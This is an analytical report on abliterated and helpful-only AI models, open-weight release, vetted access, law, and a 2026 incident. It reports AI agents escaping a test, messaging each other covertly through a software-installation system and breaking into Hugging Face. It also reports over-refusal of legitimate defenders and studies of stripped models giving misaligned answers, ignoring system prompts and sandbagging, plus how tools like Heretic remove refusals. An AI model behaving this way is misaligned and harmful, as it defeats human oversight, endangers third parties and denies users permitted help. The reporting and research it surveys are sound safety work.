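Experts can write malware without a model, or remove a model's refusals themselves. Refusals mainly stop people who can do neither. If a model is published with its refusals already removed, users don't need to know how to remove them, and Abliteration.ai's customers need only a web browser. After the April demonstration, Andy Ogles, who chairs the House committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf", which makes it more likely that the wrong person will get one.

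Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about models encouraging beginners than about the information they provide. Some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and will praise a user's idea of building a bomb, and Hunter fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Hadley argues that a model's small contributions add up over a long conversation, in which it could help choose a target, correct a misunderstanding and talk the user out of his doubts. In Hadley's view, critics are therefore wrong to look for a single answer that enables someone to build a device.

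The usual reply is that beginners are the people least able to use what the model gives them, because they can't tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake, and instructions don't supply materials or practical skill. Much of the information is also available through a search engine. This reply is reasonable for tasks that need laboratory skill, but it does little to answer Hunter, since encouragement doesn't have to be accurate to work. It is also weaker for fraud, where a beginner needs only a convincing message and can send another if the first one fails.

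Even if a released model helps unskilled attackers most, it might cause more damage by slightly improving a capable criminal group than by greatly improving a thousand beginners, most of whom give up. Comparing the two requires knowing how many people in each group attempt attacks, how much the model helps them, and how much damage a successful attack does.

### Researchers can work under controlled access

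Opponents of release also argue that researchers don't need public copies, since they can use a laboratory's model under supervision or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and keep the modified copy private.

Controlled access may also give defenders a head start. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government and cited by WXXI News in May 2026, found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the most capable closed ones. Security researchers said companies using the closed models to find and fix flaws might therefore keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. That advantage would shrink if open-weight models caught up, and George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says they are closing in on the frontier, according to 何.

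Supporters of release reply that controlled access often fails the people it is meant for. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Outsiders also struggle to find out who gets access and why. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the US government had not disclosed which "trusted partners" would receive the most powerful models early. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the arrangements, and smaller and open-source laboratories feared that the rules would favour the dominant firms.

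Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". This is a serious objection to vetted access, which deliberately gives some people abilities that it denies to others. However, publishing a stripped open-weight model doesn't give the public the stronger, less restricted models that the laboratories have. It narrows the gap only to the extent that open-weight models keep up, and as they become more capable, stripped versions become more dangerous.

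### Open sale makes the practice normal

Until recently, models with their safeguards removed came mostly from hobbyists. Critics worry that once a registered company sells them, other companies will treat the lack of safeguards as an ordinary product feature. According to Wright, Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and AI podcast host, called Abliteration.ai's model a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling jailbroken versions of the same models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found it alarming that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

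There is already some demand for such a market. Many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and computer security, and a seller can present a model without refusals as the solution. Wright suggests that companies like Abliteration.ai could also fill a gap as OpenAI and Anthropic slow some of their work.

So far, though, there is little evidence that open sale changes behaviour. The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face had already grown about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026, before the company launched its GLM-5.3 service. Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets, as WYSU (2026) pointed out, although Ogles described the software as available on "kind of the black market". The practice was already fairly normal among enthusiasts. A company with an address and paying customers is also easier to regulate than an anonymous uploader,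 so lawmakers who wanted to set rules might prefer the trade to take place in the open.

### Arditi's middle position

何 reports that Arditi wants a middle way between controlled and unrestricted models, and would like researchers to study how users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A penetration tester, for example, could then turn off refusals about exploits and keep the other safeguards.

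Companies can already make an exception to a hosted model's restrictions for one subject, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity through Daybreak. Customers can't extend the exception to other subjects because the company controls the weights.

Relaxing some safeguards while keeping others is much harder with weights that people download, because anyone who can edit a model to relax one safeguard can usually edit it again to remove the rest. The separate directions for different kinds of refusal also have much the same effect on how often a model refuses, so a user who tried to switch off only the refusals about fiction might weaken the ones about weapons as well. Arditi's proposal would need better methods for separating refusals and some way to make the remaining ones hard to remove.

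According to 何, Weidmann says that most of the demand for models stripped of their limits comes from legitimate research. If he is right, a model with adjustable limits would satisfy many of the people who now download one with none. It would not satisfy those who object to a developer setting any fixed limits, and somebody would still have to decide which limits stay fixed.

### What hosting sites allow

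Hugging Face says it can act immediately against content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Taken literally, this rule might cover any capable programming model, since most will write harmful code if a user disguises the request well enough.

In practice, Hugging Face seems to pay most attention to a model's advertised purpose, as its removal of one GLM-5.3 variant in October suggests. When Transformer, a publication about AI, looked at the site in November, the variant's creator still had other models there with labels such as "unrestricted" and "abliterated". One was a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

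Some of the other models were also open about their purpose. Other creators offered a version of a DeepSeek model for cyberattacks and a model whose name referred to offensive security. The creator of another GLM-5.3 derivative claimed in its description that tests had shown it could write ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. The creators may have exaggerated some of these claims to attract downloads, but the claims still suggest that Hugging Face doesn't apply even its narrower test consistently. Alan Woodward, the Surrey cybersecurity expert, thinks the company should open a discussion about what it hosts.

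If Hugging Face adopted a stricter rule and banned every model with its refusals removed, it would also remove models that researchers use to study refusal. It would need a way to identify the banned models, too, and refusal rates alone aren't enough for that. A middle course is to make users identify themselves or accept conditions before they download a model, but they could still pass the file on.

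GitHub, where people share software that removes models' refusals, takes an approach closer to the security profession's. Its 2021 rules allow "dual-use" code, which helps both attackers and defenders, on the grounds that publishing it benefits security research. They prohibit using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks, and GitHub can restrict dual-use code in rare cases of widespread abuse. A program like Heretic fits fairly easily within these rules because it edits a model and doesn't attack anyone's computer.

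### What the law covers

The main US measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It sets up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for publishing or distributing a model.

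Another part requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This applies to someone who attacks a company with a model stripped of its safeguards, but it doesn't mention the person who made the model or the site that hosted it.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but according to Forkast and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the voluntary framework officials drew up under it leaves out open-weight models. Forkast points out that the government could therefore review a dangerous ability in a closed model and miss the same ability in an open one. The administration has indicated that this exclusion may change as the technology advances. By then, the weights of some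 capable models will already be public, and by its own terms, the framework doesn't restrict open models after release.

As Wright notes, no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into a model, so removing them does not violate any such requirement.

A week after the April demonstration, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, opened a joint inquiry into Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), names companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba and accuses Chinese developers of illicitly copying the abilities of other models. The inquiry doesn't restrict anyone by itself, and it concerns where a model comes from, though people can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model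 just as they can from a Chinese one.

US states have moved faster than Congress on AI safety, and Trump has urged Congress to override their laws. How a state law defines a developer will largely determine whether it applies to someone who removes the safeguards from another company's model and uploads the modified model.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a person who modifies such a model can become a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that would mean retraining the whole network on about 5 trillion more. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, and abliteration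 involves no retraining, so the person who removes the refusals will almost never take on these duties, which stay with the original developer.

British law comes closer to covering distribution. Since 2008, the Computer Misuse Act has made it an offence to supply a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. A prosecutor would find this belief easier to prove against a creator who advertised a model for attacks than against one who called the same model "uncensored".

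## Do refusals hinder defenders?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and its security team found that commercial models would not help analyse the attack. The agents were OpenAI models with reduced refusals that had got out of a test. Supporters of wider access can cite the incident as evidence that refusals hinder defenders, while opponents can cite it as evidence that a laboratory may be unable to safely handle a model that refuses less.

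### The break-in

OpenAI (2026) used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, a vulnerable program to break into. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI reduced their cyber refusals and ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The agents ran on machines without direct internet access. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an internal research model. The research model, which did most of the damage, was never meant for release, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

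Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they found they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. From 8 July, they used previously unknown flaws in that system to reach the internet. There they found publicly readable login credentials for Hugging Face, which they combined with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

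METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, too much to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.

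In July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but assumed that the scorer would also check their method. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff decided not to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the installation system. It took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. It did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging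 Face announced it.

### The response at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To work out what thousands of automated actions had done, the team first sent the logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

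The team switched to GLM-5.2, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of its testing. Agents running on Hugging Face's own machines went through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. According to that reconstruction, open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the code that the attacking agents had encrypted.

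This is good evidence that safeguards can block a legitimate user in an emergency. The harm is harder to judge, because Hugging Face doesn't say how long the blocked attempts delayed its team or whether the delay allowed any further damage. It was also better placed than almost any other victim to find a substitute, since it hosts open-weight models and has the staff and hardware to run them. A hospital facing the same refusals might have had to read the logs by hand.

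The incident does not show that defenders need a model with its refusals removed, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as its developer, Z.ai, had published it. The disclosure doesn't specify whether the commercial models refused the requests or a separate filter blocked them first. If it was a filter, it would also have blocked requests to a model with its refusals removed. Running a model locally avoids the provider's filter, whatever the model's refusal training. An ordinary open-weight model is therefore enough for a company that follows Hugging Face's advice to keep one ready, provided the model will do the work.

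Hugging Face also complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were bound by one. It didn't yet know which model had attacked it, and wrongly suggested a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The imbalance was real, but OpenAI had created it by testing its models without their usual safeguards. The case therefore provides little evidence of how often criminals gain the same advantage from uncensored models that anyone can download.

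Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used OpenAI's announcement to call for "broad access to AI for every defender". But in its own disclosure, the company drew a more modest conclusion than many who cite the document. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was giving the providers feedback.

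### Did fewer refusals cause the break-in?

OpenAI could hardly have run the test with all its usual safeguards on. It says that the classifiers in its products would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. They probably would have, but they would also have flagged an agent that stayed inside the test and did exactly what OpenAI asked, because the benchmark consists of hacking. A filter that stopped the attack on Hugging Face by flagging hacking would have stopped the evaluation too. Much the same kind of safeguard got in the way of Hugging Face's investigators.

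OpenAI attributes the agents' leaving the test to three things other than reduced refusals: the impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their own assignments. An incident during training in May supports this explanation. OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files online. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to get some by attacking the software installation system. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so there was no harmful request for it to refuse.

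However, refusal training might also restrain what a model does on its own initiative. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Perhaps a model with stronger training against hacking would have stopped at that point. The May incident doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI says its training runs, too, often lack the safeguards in its products.

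In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym tasks. It then replaced the brief instructions it uses for research models with the fuller instructions and surrounding software from its products, which tell the model to stay within bounds. This could cut the tendency to attack other systems to less than a hundredth of what it had been. The results are preliminary and come from the company responsible for the incident, and the reduction may be smaller in some cases. But if they hold up, testers can make a model willing to attack its assigned target while making it much less likely to attack anyone else. They would still need some runs without the extra instructions, since a criminal who got hold of the model wouldn't include them, and those runs would need much stronger isolation.

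Another trusted tester, the UK AI Security Institute, lost control of models in July while running them with cyber safeguards off. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treats incidents involving the institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The models in the institute's runs already had internet access, and an Anthropic model took most of the unauthorised actions, so the problem is not limited to one company's models or one badly isolated network.

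These runs can't show that switching off the classifiers caused the bad behaviour either. A classifier can block an action, but it doesn't change what the model was trying to do. To measure its effect, a tester would have to run the same tasks with the classifier on and count both the unauthorised actions that still got through and the assigned tasks it blocked.

Like the institute's runs, the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of vetting. But neither case is an argument for public release, which would give similar models to people less able to contain them. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face had a security team and an outage to investigate, yet it did not work out that its own test was responsible until a week after the attack.

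### How often models refuse defensive work

The Stack reported that Hugging Face's account of being blocked stood out to security practitioners. No large survey seems to show how many incident responders have had the same experience. The closest thing to a measurement is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. The study analyzes 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake.

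The study covers three models from 2024. Software searched each answer for phrases typical of a refusal. The table gives the share of conversations that counted as refusals.

| Conversations | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| With GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| With Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
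| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

These rates are high enough to matter, especially for an automated defender. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that analyses the malware from a break-in and then hardens the system. If each step were a single request and the refusals were independent, the agent would get through both steps without a refusal only 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562). A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent may instead fail and report that it has finished, though a well-designed agent could also try again or call for help.

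However, the definition of a refusal was broad. It included answers that explained or deflected, such as advice to consult a professional, and answers that gave only general guidance. Some of these were probably still useful. The broad definition may also help explain why system hardening, which sounds like the most harmless item on the list, had the highest refusal rate.

The study recorded no refusals for log analysis, the task that commercial providers blocked for Hugging Face in July. The students' logs may have contained less attack code than Hugging Face's. Providers have also added classifiers since 2024 that react to such code regardless of the user's purpose. The study doesn't confirm Hugging Face's experience, and its refusal rates may be too high or too low for current models.

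Campbell and colleagues also found that models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They call such words the main predictor of refusal, but their totals suggest otherwise. For the overall refusal rate to be 12.2%, only about 120 of the 2,390 conversations can have contained these words. Those conversations account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had some other trigger.

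A further test in the same study supports this. The team trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only whether the request contained the suspicious words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to refuse requests based on how closely their overall meaning resembles that of a harmful request. Defenders would find this harder to avoid than a list of banned words, because an honest question about how an attack works means much the same as an attacker's question.

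Students were refused more often when they said they were authorised (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed the claim from refused requests, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses once will sometimes comply when asked again. Requests with both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but by the same arithmetic as before, that figure comes from only about ten conversations.

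### SaferAI's unfinished benchmark

Refusals can hinder evaluators as well as defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports results from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. SaferAI gave several models tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

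The cyber tasks were offensive, and Anthropic intends its public models to decline many such requests, so Claude's refusals were not obvious mistakes. But the refusals left SaferAI without a full measurement of what Claude could do. The Next Web also reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. If the cyber benchmark was never finished on Opus 4.7, the cyber comparison must be based on partial results or on some other test. Helpful-only models are supposed to prevent this confusion between a model that refuses a task and one that cannot do it. SaferAI needed a version of Claude that refused less, which only Anthropic could provide.

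GLM-5.2's zero refusals are more direct evidence on whether defenders need stripped models. If the original refuses nothing even on offensive tasks, removing its refusals would gain defenders or attackers very little. Other open-weight models refuse more. Llama-3.3-70B refused about one in fifteen requests from the student defenders, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused nearly every misuse request in the tests of Jinx. A defender who depends on one of those, or on a later GLM model with stricter training, would have a better reason to remove its refusals. It is sensible to try the original first on a realistic set of old incident logs.

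### What a request reveals about the person asking

Hugging Face said that the safeguards could not tell a responder from an attacker, and so accepted the laboratories' usual reply that a provider sees a request but not the person behind it. A provider that believed everyone who claimed to be a defender would also help any criminal who made the same claim. This makes the higher refusal rate for students who claimed authorisation more understandable. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because people use them in jailbreaks. Such caution is reasonable, but it also leads models to refuse some legitimate defenders.

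*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distrust doesn't work very well. The researchers, mostly from the AI security company Irregular, wrote two requests that differed only in their introductions. Both asked for exactly the same actions, which included collecting files likely to contain passwords and deleting the records of access. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. Such a safeguard may block an honest defender who describes an attack in detail, and a malicious user can get past it by leaving out any mention of malice.

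Linder and colleagues therefore propose that developers ignore the stated purpose and judge what the request would accomplish. Their framework asks five things:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much the answer could improve a system's security
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

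A policy based on these criteria would probably have allowed the analysis of Hugging Face's logs without any need to establish who was asking. The attack had already happened, so explaining it would contribute little to a new one. The benefit to security was large, and incident responders do such work all the time. The policy might have been stricter about decoding the attackers' programs, since the decoded versions could be reused. The framework would be less help with penetration testing, where a professional wants the model to do what an attacker would.

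The framework's designers acknowledge two weaknesses. Someone can split an attack into many small requests that each look harmless, so a provider also needs to watch for patterns across a conversation or an account. The ratings also depend on expert judgement, and the framework lets each company decide how much risk to accept. A cautious company could use all five criteria and still block most of what defenders want. But it would have to decide openly that the benefit wasn't worth the risk, which is better than blocking a request because it resembles a harmful one.

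### Whether vetted access arrives in time

When the content of a request doesn't show whether to refuse it, the laboratories rely on vetted access. In July, OpenAI's scheme came too late to help Hugging Face begin its response to an intrusion. On 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into its trusted access programme. By the time the two companies' teams connected, Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with open-weight models.

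This delay is a poor guide to how long an ordinary applicant would wait, because Hugging Face may not have applied earlier and OpenAI had an unusual reason to approve Hugging Face quickly once it knew that its own models were responsible. But the attack shows a weakness of any scheme that begins with an application. The intruders went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several in under 13 hours, so a company that applied after discovering such an attack would need approval within hours for the access to be much use.

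The scheme has grown considerably since then, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how long approval takes or how often members use the models during a live attack. The scheme's identity checks and company reviews suit defenders who apply in advance better than those already responding to an attack. There is not enough evidence to say that vetted access now reaches incident responders quickly enough, and it probably doesn't for a victim who has made no preparations.

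Specialist firms could close part of this gap. Many companies already hire outside investigators after a break-in, as both OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. A laboratory could approve those investigators in advance, so that a victim without its own access could hire one of them. This would cover many small organisations without each having to pass a review.

Vetted access to a hosted model would not help a victim that can't let its data leave its own network, or one in a country where the laboratory doesn't offer access. Approval can also lapse, and a provider's service can go down. For these reasons, Hugging Face's advice to keep a local model ready makes sense even for a company with vetted access. A local model works without a provider's permission, but it is usually less capable than the hosted one and needs hardware and people who have practised using it.

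## Do models stripped of refusals behave like the originals?

Testers use a stripped model in two ways. They can treat it as a stand-in for the original, to learn what the original could do if it didn't refuse. For this, the stripped model must match the original in everything except its refusals. They can also treat it as a sample of what an attacker would have, in which case it only needs to match the models attackers use, including their flaws.

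A stripped model is a poor substitute for the original if it still refuses some requests, has lost some skill, or does things the original never did. Researchers have found all three problems, and their extent varies greatly between models.

### Refusals that remain

In the most dramatic results, the modified models refuse almost nothing. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, put 110 openly harmful requests to five safety-trained models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. The requests covered biological and chemical weapons, malware, phishing, violent extremism and child sexual exploitation. The original models complied with 5.8% of them. Orr then abliterated the models with Heretic, which took under an hour on one consumer machine, and they complied with 98.0%. One model, from NVIDIA, refused every request before abliteration and none afterward.

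Orr works for Alice, a company that sells safety testing and so benefits from alarming results. But the count was fairly cautious, since it treated partial answers as refusals and Orr checked the judge model's verdicts. It is a good measure of willingness but, as Orr acknowledges, not of competence, because nobody tested whether the answers were correct or useful. The test also cut off each answer at 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which leaves little room for a detailed plan or a sizable program.

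Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, got much less uniform results. Young, who also used Heretic, applied four or five removal methods to each of ten models and tested the 42 stripped versions on 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing. The table gives the share of prompts refused for the five newer models.

| Model | Original | Stripped version with fewest refusals | Stripped version with most refusals |
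|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |

One version of Gemma-4-31B labeled as stripped of refusals refused slightly more than the original. A tester who trusted the label would in effect have tested an ordinary safety-trained model.

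These figures show what remains after a limited effort. Young gave each method 100 tries and rejected any edit that changed the model's responses to harmless prompts by more than a set amount. Other people had published stripped copies of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the same prompts. The copies' average scores on ability tests stayed within a point of the originals'. An attacker who compares published copies can therefore get a better stripped model than a researcher who strips a model once.

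Chance also makes a large difference. Young repeated the process on the two smallest models, changing little besides the random starting point. The refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. Two research groups could remove refusals from the same model with the same software and get copies that differ noticeably.

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer. In Young's main tests, a classifier judged only 75.1% of non-refusals harmful. Young also cites an experiment in which a similar edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a security task only from 46% to 50%.

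Training a model not to refuse can also leave some refusals behind, as it did in helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini refused in some subject areas, though it was often easier to jailbreak there than the original. Orr's tests included Dolphin 3.0, a public model that its makers had fine-tuned to be uncensored. It refused 47 of the 110 requests before abliteration.

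### How much skill is lost

Abliteration usually does little damage to general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores on MMLU, an earlier version of the MMLU-Pro exam, for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction changed five models' scores by less than one percentage point and lowered the sixth's by 2.1 points. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports losses of 0 to 3.6 points on the same exam for four models. That study also found signs that abliteration weakened moral judgement in Gemma and Qwen models, but not in Llama-based ones.

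Performance on tasks with many steps can fall much more. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared several abliteration tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 points, about a quarter of that model's original score. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the refusal direction from four models that reason at length before answering typically cut their scores on hard mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of the original score.

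Small errors that build up could explain the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that abliteration lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. On a test with one step per question, the score would fall by one percentage point. On a task where all 50 steps have to be right, the success rate would fall from about 61% (0.99^50) to about 36% (0.98^50).

The 2026 results look milder. Across Young's 42 stripped models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But Young switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the tests may have missed the kind of damage found in reasoning models.

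People who remove refusals from models often check for damage by comparing how the original and edited models would begin their answers to harmless prompts. This check is quick but can miss serious damage. Young found no relation between this measure and how much a model's abilities changed. One version of Gemma-4-31B, made with a correction for the model's architecture, passed the check but lost 53 points on a programming test.

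Public copies can have flaws that barely show up on a general exam. The post *what does abliteration actually cost* tests an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B downloaded about 216,000 times. It scored only 0.66 points lower than the original on MMLU, but lost 5.75 and 6.87 points on two versions of TruthfulQA, a test in which the popular answer is usually wrong. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2024. But another post, *what abliteration actually costs and why kl won't tell you*, points out that simple tricks can get about two thirds of the multiple-choice version right without reading the questions. So a lower score is weak evidence that a model has become less truthful.

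The losses on long tasks matter most to evaluators of dangerous capabilities, because planning an attack or breaking into a network takes many steps. The safety gap toolkit measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where such losses are least likely to show.

### New problems in helpful-only models

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tests for this effect in five models that others had already trained or edited not to refuse. One was the 32-billion-parameter version of Jinx, the public set of stripped models, and another was an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B. The other three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

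The table lists the main problems the researchers singled out in each model. A dash means only that they did not single out the model for that problem.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Refusals of harmful requests | Regret after complying | Agreement with delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx 32B | Often, some extreme | — | Often | Yes |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5-35B | Some | — | — | Yes |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | Occasional | — | — | Yes |
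| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | — | Sometimes | Often | — |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | — | To some extent | — | Yes |

Jinx behaved by far the worst. It answered open-ended questions by suggesting dangerous or criminal acts and expressing a wish for world domination. It also sometimes invented instructions telling it to disregard human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was much milder. Its misaligned answers mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers think this preference could be very dangerous in a more capable model.

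Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often called their own harmful answers inappropriate when users asked about them right afterward. Training had changed how the models responded to harmful requests but not how they described their own standards. A tester who questions such a model halfway through a long task might therefore trigger refusals, though the researchers don't report testing this.

Most of the models also supported users who expressed delusions. Perhaps the effort to stop them refusing also taught them not to challenge the user at all. This fits the worry of NCITE's Samuel Hunter that stripped models will encourage people who need someone to disagree with them.

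The researchers then used system prompts to tell the models to refuse harmful requests. Most of them complied with the requests anyway, although they could follow other system prompt instructions. This weakens Hartford's argument that developers should start with an unrestricted model and add their own limits. Developers could still put a separate filter around the model, but they can't count on the model to enforce a limit when told to.

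Researchers gave helpful-only Opus 4.5 simple arithmetic and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with its assigned goal. It deliberately gave wrong answers much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, which is a direct problem for capability testing. In its written reasoning, it prioritised the goal over accuracy. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, so the two versions may differ partly in how readily they spot a test. The other models underperformed about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often.

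A model can also remain politically biased after losing its refusals. Alibaba trains its Qwen models not to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The abliterated Qwen no longer refused questions about these subjects, but its answers often strongly favoured the party, especially in Chinese. Jinx, another model built from Qwen, also gave such answers and still refused some of the questions.

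### Is training against refusals to blame?

Only the organisations that made these five models know exactly how the models were trained, so the researchers trained their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The new models developed many of the same faults as the five, and misalignment generally increased as training continued.

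Further training of any kind might have caused this, since even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers ran a control that replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and did not show extreme misalignment. This is good evidence that the examples of harmful compliance matter. But the control covered only the stage in which models learn from examples, so it doesn't isolate the effects of reinforcement learning.

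The source of the examples and the starting model also made a difference. Training a base model to comply often produced more misalignment than training a safety-trained one, so leaving out safety training from the start does not guarantee a better helpful-only model.

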